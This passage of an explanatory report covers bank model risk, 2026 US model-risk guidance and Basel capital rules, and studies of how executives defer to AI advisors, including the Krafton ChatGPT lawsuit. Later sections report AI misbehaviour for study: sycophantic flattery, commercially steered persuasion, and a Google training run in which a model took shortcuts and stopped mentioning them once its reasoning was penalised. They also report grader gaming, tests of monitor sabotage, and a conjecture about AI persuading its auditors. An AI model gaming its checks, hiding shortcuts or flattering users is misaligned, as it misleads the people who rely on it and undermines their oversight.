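Pernell and her colleagues propose two reasons. Risk officers wanted to show shareholders that they could do more than say no, so they promised to maximize "risk-adjusted returns". In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says risk officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the permitted limit and treated the margin for error as waste. Appointing a risk officer may also have made other managers less careful, because, as she told the University of Toronto, it suggested someone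 else was already handling risk.

The two findings can both be true. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much power the officer had. Citigroup had a chief risk officer, David Bushnell, but his department raised its risk limits as part of a company-wide effort to expand. Neither study can easily rule out that a bank's existing plans shaped its decisions about the risk officer. A cautious bank may pay its risk officer well, and a bank that intends to trade more derivatives may appoint one to satisfy its regulator.

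The kind of risk officer a bank appoints probably matters too. The management scholar Anette Mikes found that some risk departments concentrate on measurement, while others distrust numbers and present scenarios and expert opinions about new dangers to top management. A bank that appoints an officer who concentrates on measurement may improve only its VaR reports.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge, including the principle that critics should have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. It also keeps the advice to look for assumptions that several models share.

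It is looser in other respects. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A schedule that depends on the model has replaced the yearly review. A bank may use a model before validating it if it has an "urgent business need", which JPMorgan's London office would surely have claimed in January 2012. The bank must also pay more attention to the model's limitations and tell the people concerned.

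The definition of a model is also narrower and now excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. It would still cover JPMorgan's VaR model, because that model rested on statistical theory, but not the approval rates that misled Citigroup's managers about the loans they were buying.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other kinds of AI model. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use AI. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

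The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on what the agency, following a recent executive order, calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend more on how much harm a system could do and how freely it can act than on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may need closer monitoring than an advanced one that only drafts memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no requirements for banks and treats model risk management principles only as something that "may be instructive".

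### Expected shortfall, still waiting

After the crisis, the Basel Committee decided to base capital for trading on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes, and to make banks use data from a period of market stress. With expected shortfall, the figure for the ordinary $1 billion portfolio stays at about $23 million, while the figure for the position with a 0.5 percent chance of losing $500 million rises from zero to $100 million.

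Two other parts of the 2019 version of the Committee's rules may matter more for assets like mortgage CDOs. A bank must use a standard formula instead of its own model for securitized products, and it must hold extra capital against any market factor for which it can't find at least 24 real prices a year.

Large banks in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom were still not using expected shortfall to set their capital in late 2026.

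US regulators proposed in March 2026 to adopt the new trading rules, but without the "output floor" for banks' markets businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). The floor limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models instead of the standard formula. Omitting it would remove a protection against the under-reporting that Behn and his colleagues found in Germany.

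The European Union had put the rules off several times, most recently to 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary relief. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) describes multipliers that adjust the capital the new rules produce. Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years* (2026) describes the relief more simply, as a delay until the end of 2029. According to Mondo Visione, officials had said in March that they planned to cancel the increase in capital for up to three years. Mondo Visione also gives the European Banking Authority's estimate that the rules would raise capital for market risk by about 30 percent on average. A bank whose requirement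 rose from €1 billion to €1.3 billion would multiply the new figure by about 0.77 to bring it back to €1 billion.

In July 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed starting most of its version of the rules in January 2027 but delaying the part on banks' own models, which includes expected shortfall, until January 2028.

The Commission said the relief was meant to keep European banks from being at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Each government has a reason to wait for the others, so competition between financial centers has delayed for years a measure that regulators chose because VaR had failed in 2008.

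### Controls that need a backtest

| Control | Does it depend on backtesting? |
|---|---|
| VaR, with a capital penalty for exceptions | Yes |
| Expected shortfall | Largely, and the Basel rules test the model by counting VaR exceptions |
| Independent validation | Partly, since reviewers can also question assumptions and redo the arithmetic |
| Supervisors' stress tests | No, since the scenario may never happen |
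| Initial margin and limits on face value | No |
| A powerful chief risk officer | No |

Backtesting would probably have exposed the error in JPMorgan's new model fairly soon. The bank reported a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed on one day in twenty. If returns are normally distributed and the reported figure is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about one day in five. But a backtest needs accurate prices, and the London traders had begun to value their positions at whichever end of the market's price range made losses look smaller. JPMorgan later cut its reported revenue for the quarter by $660 million.

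Backtesting was never possible for the safest mortgage tranches. At the default rate that Standard & Poor's assumed for AAA mortgage securities, a validator would have had to follow about 12,500 of them for three years to expect even one default, and they would all have depended on the same housing market. A validator could have questioned the assumed correlation or asked what would happen if house prices fell, as some analysts did, but could not have used past results to show that the rating was wrong.

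The controls in the last three rows of the table therefore matter most for rare losses, but they are also cruder. For example, a limit on face value treats a risky tranche and a safe one alike, so traders have a fair argument for an exception, and the people enforcing the limit can't point to a failed test in reply.

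## How far do executives defer to AI advisors?

The 2026 guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, and nobody has to validate a chatbot before a chief executive asks it about an acquisition. Most evidence about executives' reliance on AI advisors (AI systems they consult about decisions) comes from surveys. The main surveys were funded by companies that sell AI, data products or advice on using them.

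### What executives told pollsters

The German software company SAP produced the most quoted figures. In December 2024, its pollster, Wakefield Research, surveyed 300 senior executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. According to SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), 44 percent would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned to make, and 38 percent would trust AI to make business decisions for them.

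The survey is best known for finding that 74 percent had more confidence in AI's advice than in other people's, but SAP's documents describe those other people differently. The press release uses "family and friends", while the accompanying graphic, SAP's *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), uses "colleagues and friends" and limits the question to business advice. It would be unsurprising if an executive preferred a chatbot's advice on pricing to a relative's, but much more important if he preferred it to his finance director's. The graphic also gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, although a random sample of 300 people would have one of about 5.7.

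Executives gave more cautious answers to Capgemini, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. They worked for organizations with more than $10 billion in revenue, across 16 countries, according to Capgemini's *In a shift from AI hype to AI realism*. Asked about strategic decisions, such as acquisitions or entering a new market, only 17 percent said they used AI as standard practice at several stages, while 42 percent used it for some decisions and 31 percent were experimenting. Just 1 percent thought AI could make some strategic decisions on its own within three years.

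The most dramatic claims come from Britain. Systems Digest's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI* carries a press release from Confluent, which sells software for moving data in real time. Confluent's pollster surveyed 200 owners, founders and senior executives in the second half of 2025 and found that 62 percent used AI "to make the majority of their decisions" and 46 percent relied on AI more than on their colleagues' advice. On the web page for the full report, Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, the same 62 percent "use AI to make their decisions", which could mean only occasionally. The page also reports that 59 percent still frequently rely on gut instinct, and that 85 percent want to hire a "Data Streaming Engineer", a specialist in the kind of product Confluent sells.

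All three companies asked what happens when AI and the executive disagree, which is the most useful question for measuring deference.

| Survey | What executives reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Would override a planned decision because of AI insights | 44% |
| Confluent | Second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with AI | 70% |
| Capgemini | Follow AI's recommendation | 1% |
| Capgemini | Explain their reasoning to the AI and work toward a better decision with it | 39% |
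| Capgemini | Have the AI redo the analysis or make a new recommendation | 17% |
| Capgemini | Discuss it with their team and decide jointly | 27% |
| Capgemini | Override AI's recommendation | 16% |

These answers conflict less than they seem to. An executive who has second thoughts after reading an AI's analysis, has his team check it and then changes the plan could answer truthfully and be counted in SAP's 44 percent, Confluent's 70 percent and Capgemini's 27 percent. He would not be deferring to the AI, because he relied on his team's check.

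Capgemini's figure of 1 percent probably understates the share of executives who defer to AI, because few would tell a pollster that they simply do what the software recommends. Capgemini also counts the 56 percent who go back to the AI as "collaborating" with it, but asking the same system again is not an independent check. If all of them ended up accepting its answer, the share who defer would be 57 percent, so the true figure could lie almost anywhere between 1 and 57 percent. Only a quarter of the organizations had systems for validating and reviewing AI output.

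Surveys by sponsors with other interests give a different impression. Decision Marketing's *UK bosses say data trust is a must* describes one by the *Financial Times*, whose business depends on people trusting established publications. The roughly 500 decision-makers surveyed said they relied mainly on human contacts, evidence, sources that challenged their assumptions, and credible brands.

The surveys also differ on who trusts AI most. *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice* (Shein, 2025) reports that 85 percent of board members in SAP's survey favored AI's advice, compared with 58 percent of other executives. In Capgemini's survey, chief executives and the heads of finance and operations trusted AI least.

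### An experiment with wrong answers

In an experiment, researchers can observe people following advice instead of relying on them to admit it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered 9,593 questions. Each question was a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, how much does the pen cost? The answer that springs to mind is 20 cents, but the correct answer is 10 cents.

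The main experiment took place in a university laboratory and worked like this:

1. The researchers gave 238 people a chatbot beside each puzzle, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another 121 people had no chatbot.
2. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It gave a short, confident explanation either way.
3. People could consult it or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers.

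Participants opened the chatbot for slightly more than half the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong.

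The 80 percent figure exaggerates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. It excludes puzzles for which they never opened the chatbot, and they followed wrong advice on only about 42 percent of all the puzzles where it was available. Many would also have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one. People without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right, while those with a faulty one got 31.5 percent right. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, they got about 27 fewer puzzles right per 100 because of it, which is still a large effect given that a minute's arithmetic would have disproved the advice.

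Shaw and Nave then tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. In an online experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When this group asked for advice and it was wrong, they rejected it 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. Even with rewards and feedback, people still followed most of the wrong advice.

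Researchers led by the University of Bath have suggested that managers are most likely to hand over their thinking to AI under intense time pressure. Another experiment by Shaw and Nave gives this little support, at least for puzzles. Participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those with no limit. Among participants who rejected the wrong advice, those with the time limit more often came up with another wrong answer.

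### Managers forecasting a share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published by *Harvard Business Review*, with more than 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone or to discuss the question in small groups without AI. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

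Executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to one another lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, while the discussion group became less likely to do so. The researchers took the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can influence experienced managers within minutes. It is weaker evidence of deference, which depends on how far each manager moved toward ChatGPT's figure or argument and whether he questioned it first. The experiment also had no group of managers who reconsidered their forecasts alone, and some might have raised theirs after another look at a rising chart.

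### Would executives with staff and money at stake do the same?

An executive considering an acquisition has analysts, lawyers and weeks or months to check an answer, and has far more than 20 cents at stake. Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzles were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so an executive who distrusts it may be less likely to do so than the average participant.

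In other ways an executive is worse placed than the participants. A participant could check the price of the pen by adding two numbers, but nobody can check a recommendation to enter the Brazilian market that way. The participants who improved had a reward and immediate feedback. An executive has the reward, but may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake, and even then he can't be sure that the advice caused it. His staff are a safeguard only if he asks them, and 65 percent of the British leaders in Confluent's survey said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI.

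Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, so people have better reason to follow them. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible if the system is statistically superior. With stronger models, people will also see fewer errors that might put them on their guard.

### Krafton and the $250 million payment

The best-documented case of a chief executive acting on AI advice comes from a lawsuit. Krafton, a South Korean video-game publisher, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021. It promised the sellers an earnout, a further payment that depended on later sales. Fortune (2026) puts the earnout at $250 million. The studio's leaders kept control of its operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specific kinds of misconduct.

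In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which ruled on the dispute in March 2026, reconstructed what the chief executive, Changhan Kim, did next:

1. Kim thought Krafton had overpaid for the studio and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". He began to consider firing its leaders.
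2. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that firing them would probably not cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit.
3. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park about the contract.
4. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.
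5. He asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. Its plan included appealing to the game's fans, locking down the rights to publish the game online and preparing material for a legal defense.
6. Over the next month, the court found, Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations". On 1 July it dismissed the studio's three leaders.

The court decided that Krafton had no valid cause for the dismissals. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the court ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive and extended the period for meeting the sales target by more than eight months. A later phase of the case was to determine any damages.

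Kim seems to have deferred to ChatGPT only about methods, and only once its advice suited him. When its first answer agreed with Park's warning, he overrode both and pursued his goal anyway. An executive who trusted the system would have given weight to the unwelcome answer too.

Even there, the chatbot's influence is uncertain, because Krafton's head of strategy and its lawyers also worked on the plan, and an aggressive human consultant might well have proposed the same steps. The task force is the clearest exception, since the court traced the idea for it directly to ChatGPT.

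Krafton's public reasons for the dismissals were a cover, but they did not appeal to the AI's authority. Krafton told the leaders that they were about to release the game too early, and only later cited their reduced roles and their downloads of company files. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder reads the record as showing that the plan came before the business reasons. ChatGPT helped design that public case. Kim never intended outsiders to see the conversations, and he admitted at trial that he had deleted some. The surviving conversations helped persuade the court that the stated reasons were a pretext, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026).

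### AI in the boardroom

A few companies have given AI a formal place in their decisions. The Capgemini Research Institute lists two investment companies, International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi and MGX, that have added AI systems to their boards as observers. At Salesforce, which sells AI products, the chief executive, Marc Benioff, uses an AI to grade draft strategies and suggest improvements.

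The American investment firm General Atlantic has given an AI system called Ada a non-voting seat on its investment committee. Ada draws on 45 years of the firm's deals and agrees with the human members 80 to 90 percent of the time. This rate doesn't measure how far they defer to it, because members who ignored Ada could agree with it just as often if the cases were obvious. A better measure would be how often members change their minds after Ada disagrees with them.

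### An adviser that executives prefer not to mention

An AI's recommendation can protect executives from blame only if they can show it to others, as bankers could point to a AAA rating. But in an SAP study cited by Capgemini, 54 percent of top executives admitted concealing their use of AI. In Capgemini's own survey, 72 percent of those who preferred not to discuss their use publicly were worried about their reputation if a decision influenced by AI went wrong. They apparently expect to be blamed more if they mention the AI.

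Blaming the software may not work in court either. In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled on a case in which US officials had used ChatGPT to sort grants by whether they involved diversity, equity and inclusion. The law firm Sidley's advice to companies about the ruling, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), is that blaming the software is not a defense.

Executives may still use AI to reassure themselves. In Confluent's survey, 83 percent said they felt "less stressed when AI backs them up", according to DIGIT. Executives who trust the system could give this answer, but so could those who have already decided and want support. The surveys can't distinguish between the two groups because none recorded what executives wanted to do before consulting the AI.

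In Capgemini's survey, 24 percent of executives listed pressure to prove that their decisions were "better than AI's" among their main concerns. This is an early sign that AI could become better protection from blame, because an executive under that pressure has to explain overruling the AI but may not have to explain following it.

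## How does an AI advisor differ from a risk model?

A value-at-risk (VaR) report gives an executive one estimate, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. He can ask an AI advisor what that estimate means, whether to believe it and what to do about it. He may act on the report or the advice without checking it independently, but the two can mislead him in different ways.

### Scope

VaR's narrowness did harm when people thought the figure settled whether a bank was safe. It also made the figure easier to criticize, because anyone could look up which positions, probability and holding period it covered. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates" and warns that using one beyond its intended purpose adds risk.

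A general-purpose AI has no obvious limits on its intended use. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots". The same system may draft a letter and advise on a merger, but its skill at drafting letters is poor evidence that its merger advice is sound.

An AI advisor also helps choose the question. If a chief executive asks how to pay for the purchase of a rival, the advisor might first discuss whether he should buy it at all, or it might only compare a loan with a share issue. Every statement in that comparison could be true, so fact-checking would not reveal the omission. Krafton's chief executive got his takeover plan from ChatGPT this way, by asking what to do next after its first answer disappointed him.

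### Persuasion

Unlike a VaR report, an AI advisor can argue with someone who doubts it, and in writing it now does so more persuasively than champion debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. Most of the debaters later returned to be coached with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

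| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell which claims were false.

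An executive with a staff might do better than these participants, who were taking an online survey and had nobody to check claims for them. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, whereas an executive normally asks for advice. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. That decline would come too late for some business decisions, such as an acquisition that a company signs within days of the conversation and can't undo.

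### Flattery

Researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average they sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering AI or a more neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering AI were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted the AI more.

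An experiment on economic choices did not fit the earlier evidence, which suggests that an AI will approve whatever an executive already wants to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing up a portfolio or forecasting the stock market. All participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding.

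The AI did flatter people, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

Flattering advice can still help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the AI gave about 63 percent more supporting arguments than opposing ones, or roughly five for every three. If someone had thought of only two arguments, both for his own side, five supporting arguments and three opposing ones would still give him three objections he hadn't thought of. The benefit shrank when they made the AI more flattering.

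The two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. The experiment on quarrels compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, while the experiment on economic choices compared AI advice with no advice. So a flattering advisor can be worse than a neutral one and still better than no advisor. Neither experiment compared the AI with a competent colleague, such as the finance director an executive can usually ask.

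An AI advisor can also leave an executive too confident, even if the executive checks every fact it gives and finds them all correct. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident in their decisions as well as more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that flattery needn't involve any false statement, because an AI can select the evidence that fits what the user already believes. In its experiment, participants tried to work out a rule behind sets of numbers, and those using a standard GPT model grew more confident by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third.

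### Reasons that may not be the real ones

VaR reports come without reasons, but a quant can usually work out where a figure came from. At JPMorgan in 2012, for example, investigators traced part of a misleading VaR to one wrong division in a spreadsheet. An AI advisor gives reasons for its recommendations in plain language, but the same system generates those reasons, and they may not describe what produced the recommendation.

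An accident at Google shows how the two can come apart. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and a model can learn to earn the reward by a shortcut. A model that is supposed to fix a program might alter the tests that check it, for example. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally fell on the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what followed, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

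- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the course of training.
- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

In a similar run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence. Similarly, a bank that punished traders for mentioning limit breaches in their e-mails would soon have fewer such e-mails, and perhaps more breaches.

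The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, and the tasks were nothing like advising on a merger. But the episode is a good reason not to treat an AI's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer. An executive can instead treat the explanation as a set of claims to check. If an AI recommends selling an asset because a lender can demand cash at two days' notice, the treasurer can check the contract for that clause without knowing why the AI mentioned it.

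### Judging the advice afterwards

A bank can compare its one-day VaR with about 250 daily trading results a year. Strategic advice produces far fewer results to check. Suppose an AI is right about 60 percent of major yes-or-no decisions, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A standard statistical test would need about 150 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the AI from the coin. At five such decisions a year, that takes thirty years, and the company will have replaced the AI many times by then.

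It is also difficult to tell whether an AI's advice was right. If a bank sells an asset on an AI's recommendation and the price then rises, the sale may still have been wise, because it protected the bank against a risk that didn't materialize. If a company enters the Brazilian market and does badly, nobody can observe how it would have done by staying at home. Ratings of mortgage CDOs presented some of the same difficulty, so in this respect AI advice is more like a AAA rating than like VaR.

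Companies could evaluate an AI's advice more easily if they also asked it for forecasts. An AI that recommends entering Brazil can also predict first-year sales, and the company can compare the prediction with actual sales a year later. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends a similar comparison for models that depend heavily on expert judgment, because it helps to evaluate that judgment. Accurate forecasts would not show whether the advice accounts for rare disasters, though, since LTCM failed even though its partners were often right about prices.

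### Who steers whom

Traders gamed VaR, and bankers gamed credit ratings. People can also game an AI advisor by rewording a question until they like the answer. But the advisor might also steer the person who consults it, either because its supplier wants that or because training gave it goals its developers didn't intend.

Suppliers have a commercial motive to steer an AI's advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products. Merely listing those products first had no clear effect on what people bought. The assistants' influence depended on how they promoted the products and how openly they did so. An executive who asks an AI which software to buy therefore has reason to consider who makes the AI, and may learn little from the order of its list alone.

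The evidence on unintended goals comes mostly from tests and training runs. Google's accidental penalty produced a model that quietly took shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's released model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The problem may be shrinking, since *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

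Developers still have a limited understanding of why training makes such behavior more or less common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), written by researchers from several organizations, describes a method for measuring the training pressures involved. It says that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject.

An AI might slant its advice to executives to pursue a goal of its own. This worry is reasonable, but it is conjecture, because the experiments don't show an AI combining persuasion with cheating. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, and the cheating occurred in tasks with nobody to advise. Hackenburg and colleagues do raise the possibility that a system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people assigned to audit it.

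A milder version seems more likely and requires no scheme. If a developer trains an AI on whether users like its advice, the AI is rewarded long before anyone knows how the advice turned out. It could then learn to give advice that looks good for the next few quarters. Bankers had much the same incentive when they earned a bonus on the day they signed a ten-year deal.

### Advice that carries itself out

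When a bank's VaR exceeds its limit, a person still has to place the order to sell, whereas an AI agent can place it itself. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's November 2026 framework for bank examiners distinguishes two kinds of human control over such agents. A human "in the loop" approves each action before the agent takes it. A human "on the loop" monitors the agent and must have a practical ability to step in.

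A high volume of actions pushes companies to watch an agent rather than approve each action. If an agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all takes more than 33 hours, or about four full-time people. Those reviewers may also start to approve payments without thinking, much as many participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed a chatbot's wrong answers. The framework suggests that how much humans are involved could depend partly on whether an action is reversible. A bank can usually recover a mistaken transfer to one of its own accounts, but it can't easily buy back billions of dollars of securities that it has sold in a falling market.

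An agent that acts at once also leaves no time for anyone to object. In December 2006, Goldman's managers argued about their mortgage positions for three hours before anyone sold.

### What an AI advisor does better

An executive who doesn't understand a VaR calculation can ask an AI to explain it, ask again if he still doesn't follow, and then ask what it leaves out. He doesn't have to arrange a meeting or find the courage to admit his confusion to a colleague. At Citigroup, Prince had to overrule his own managers to meet the man who ran the CDO desk.

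An executive can also ask an AI advisor for the opposing case. An employee who argues against the boss's plans risks being removed, as Jeffrey Kronthal was at Merrill Lynch. An AI has no job to lose, though it may be inclined to please. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the AI's unprompted objections changed people's choices, which suggests that asking for counterarguments would help, though the study didn't test this.

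An AI advisor's greatest advantage over a risk model may be that it can read documents. Citigroup's super-senior exposure came from 47 CDOs. If each held a hundred securities and each security had a 200-page prospectus, the documents would run to 940,000 pages, which would take one person more than nine years of full-time work to read at fifty pages an hour. An AI could search them for the share of subprime loans or for terms that let a manager swap in new mortgages, and the bank's staff could check a sample of what it found. Gene Park's colleague at AIG found the subprime share without AI, but few people tried, and with AI it would have taken much less work.

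### The same few systems

Many firms rely on the same AI advisors, a weakness these advisors share with the models that banks used before 2008. If competing banks ask the same AI about the same market, they may get the same advice with the same omissions.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the AI brought people who disagreed closer together. This may have improved each person's decision, but the same effect across a market could lead more firms to hold the same positions. Crowded positions hurt LTCM when everyone sold at once. The effect on markets is an inference, since the study's participants weren't trading with one another. Firms might also make different decisions because they ask the AI different questions and supply different data.

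Shared reliance on an AI may also be harder to notice than it was with the copula. Every quant knew that other banks used the same formula, but two executives who consult the same AI get answers in different words, and each may think he has received a private opinion. A second AI is only a partial check. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard questions to 54 other models from eight companies, their own model was about as flattering as the average one.

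Suppliers of AI advisors also gain influence that the inventors of VaR never had. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that banking regulators have begun to examine AI more closely because they are concerned about financial stability. Their concern does not establish that shared AI advice has yet caused a crowded trade.

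### Which model-risk rules carry over?

The 2026 guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, but it tells banks to use their ordinary risk management to decide what controls such tools need. Several of its principles apply fairly well to these tools.

| Principle | How well it suits an AI advisor |
|---|---|
| Effective challenge by informed, independent critics | Well, if the critics can see the conversation |
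| Looking for assumptions that several models share | Well, and it should include the use of one supplier by many departments |
| Stating what a model is for | Partly, since a company can restrict its staff but the AI will answer almost anything |
| Comparing output with results | Only for forecasts that come due soon |
| Validating a supplier's product | Poorly, since the supplier may keep its data and methods secret and change the system at any time |

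AI is especially difficult to validate because the same question can produce different answers and a supplier can update the model without the customer doing anything. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests adapting the scope and frequency of checks to both problems. A company could keep a fixed set of questions, ask each one several times, and repeat the test after every update. The framework also mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

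Effective challenge is the most useful principle in the table and the easiest to evade. It depends on someone with expertise and standing knowing that a model is in use. When a chief executive conceals his use of a chatbot, as many executives admit to doing, nobody can challenge it. A company that wants this control would have to show the conversation to the people reviewing the decision.

### Asking about $40 billion

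Suppose the chief executive of a large bank learns that the bank holds $40 billion of AAA-rated mortgage-backed securities. They earn 0.2 percentage points more than they cost to fund, or $80 million a year. Should the bank keep them?

He starts with the VaR report. The securities have no daily prices, so the quants have used the history of AAA corporate bonds, whose daily standard deviation of 0.05 percent equals $20 million on this holding. The one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 × $20 million, or about $47 million, which sounds harmless for a holding of this size. If he asks about the price history, he will learn that it comes from a different kind of asset, and that should worry him. But the VaR figure would be the same whether the mortgages were sound or likely to default, and it includes no recommendation.

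Next he asks an AI advisor about the securities. If he writes that they are rated AAA and that he is inclined to keep them, the experiments suggest the advisor will give him more arguments for keeping them than for selling. It will probably also raise some objections, for example that the securities would be hard to sell and that they all depend on house prices. He may end up better informed but also overconfident.

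He could instead hide his preference and ask how likely a $10 billion loss would have to be before selling made sense. The answer is $80 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.8 percent a year. If the chance is greater than that, about 1 in 125, the income doesn't cover the expected loss. Knowing this threshold helps him decide more than anything in the VaR report does.

But then the executive has to know the chance of a loss. If the AI estimates it at 0.3 percent, the expected loss is $30 million a year and he keeps the securities. At 2 percent, the expected loss is $200 million and he sells. The AI could give several paragraphs of sensible reasons for either estimate, and the bank has no past results that would show which is right.

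An AI trained only on text written by 2006 would have read many confident statements that house prices don't fall nationwide. Today's AI models have read about the 2008 crisis and would recognize the danger immediately, so a good answer about 2008 is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of security that nobody has yet seen fail.

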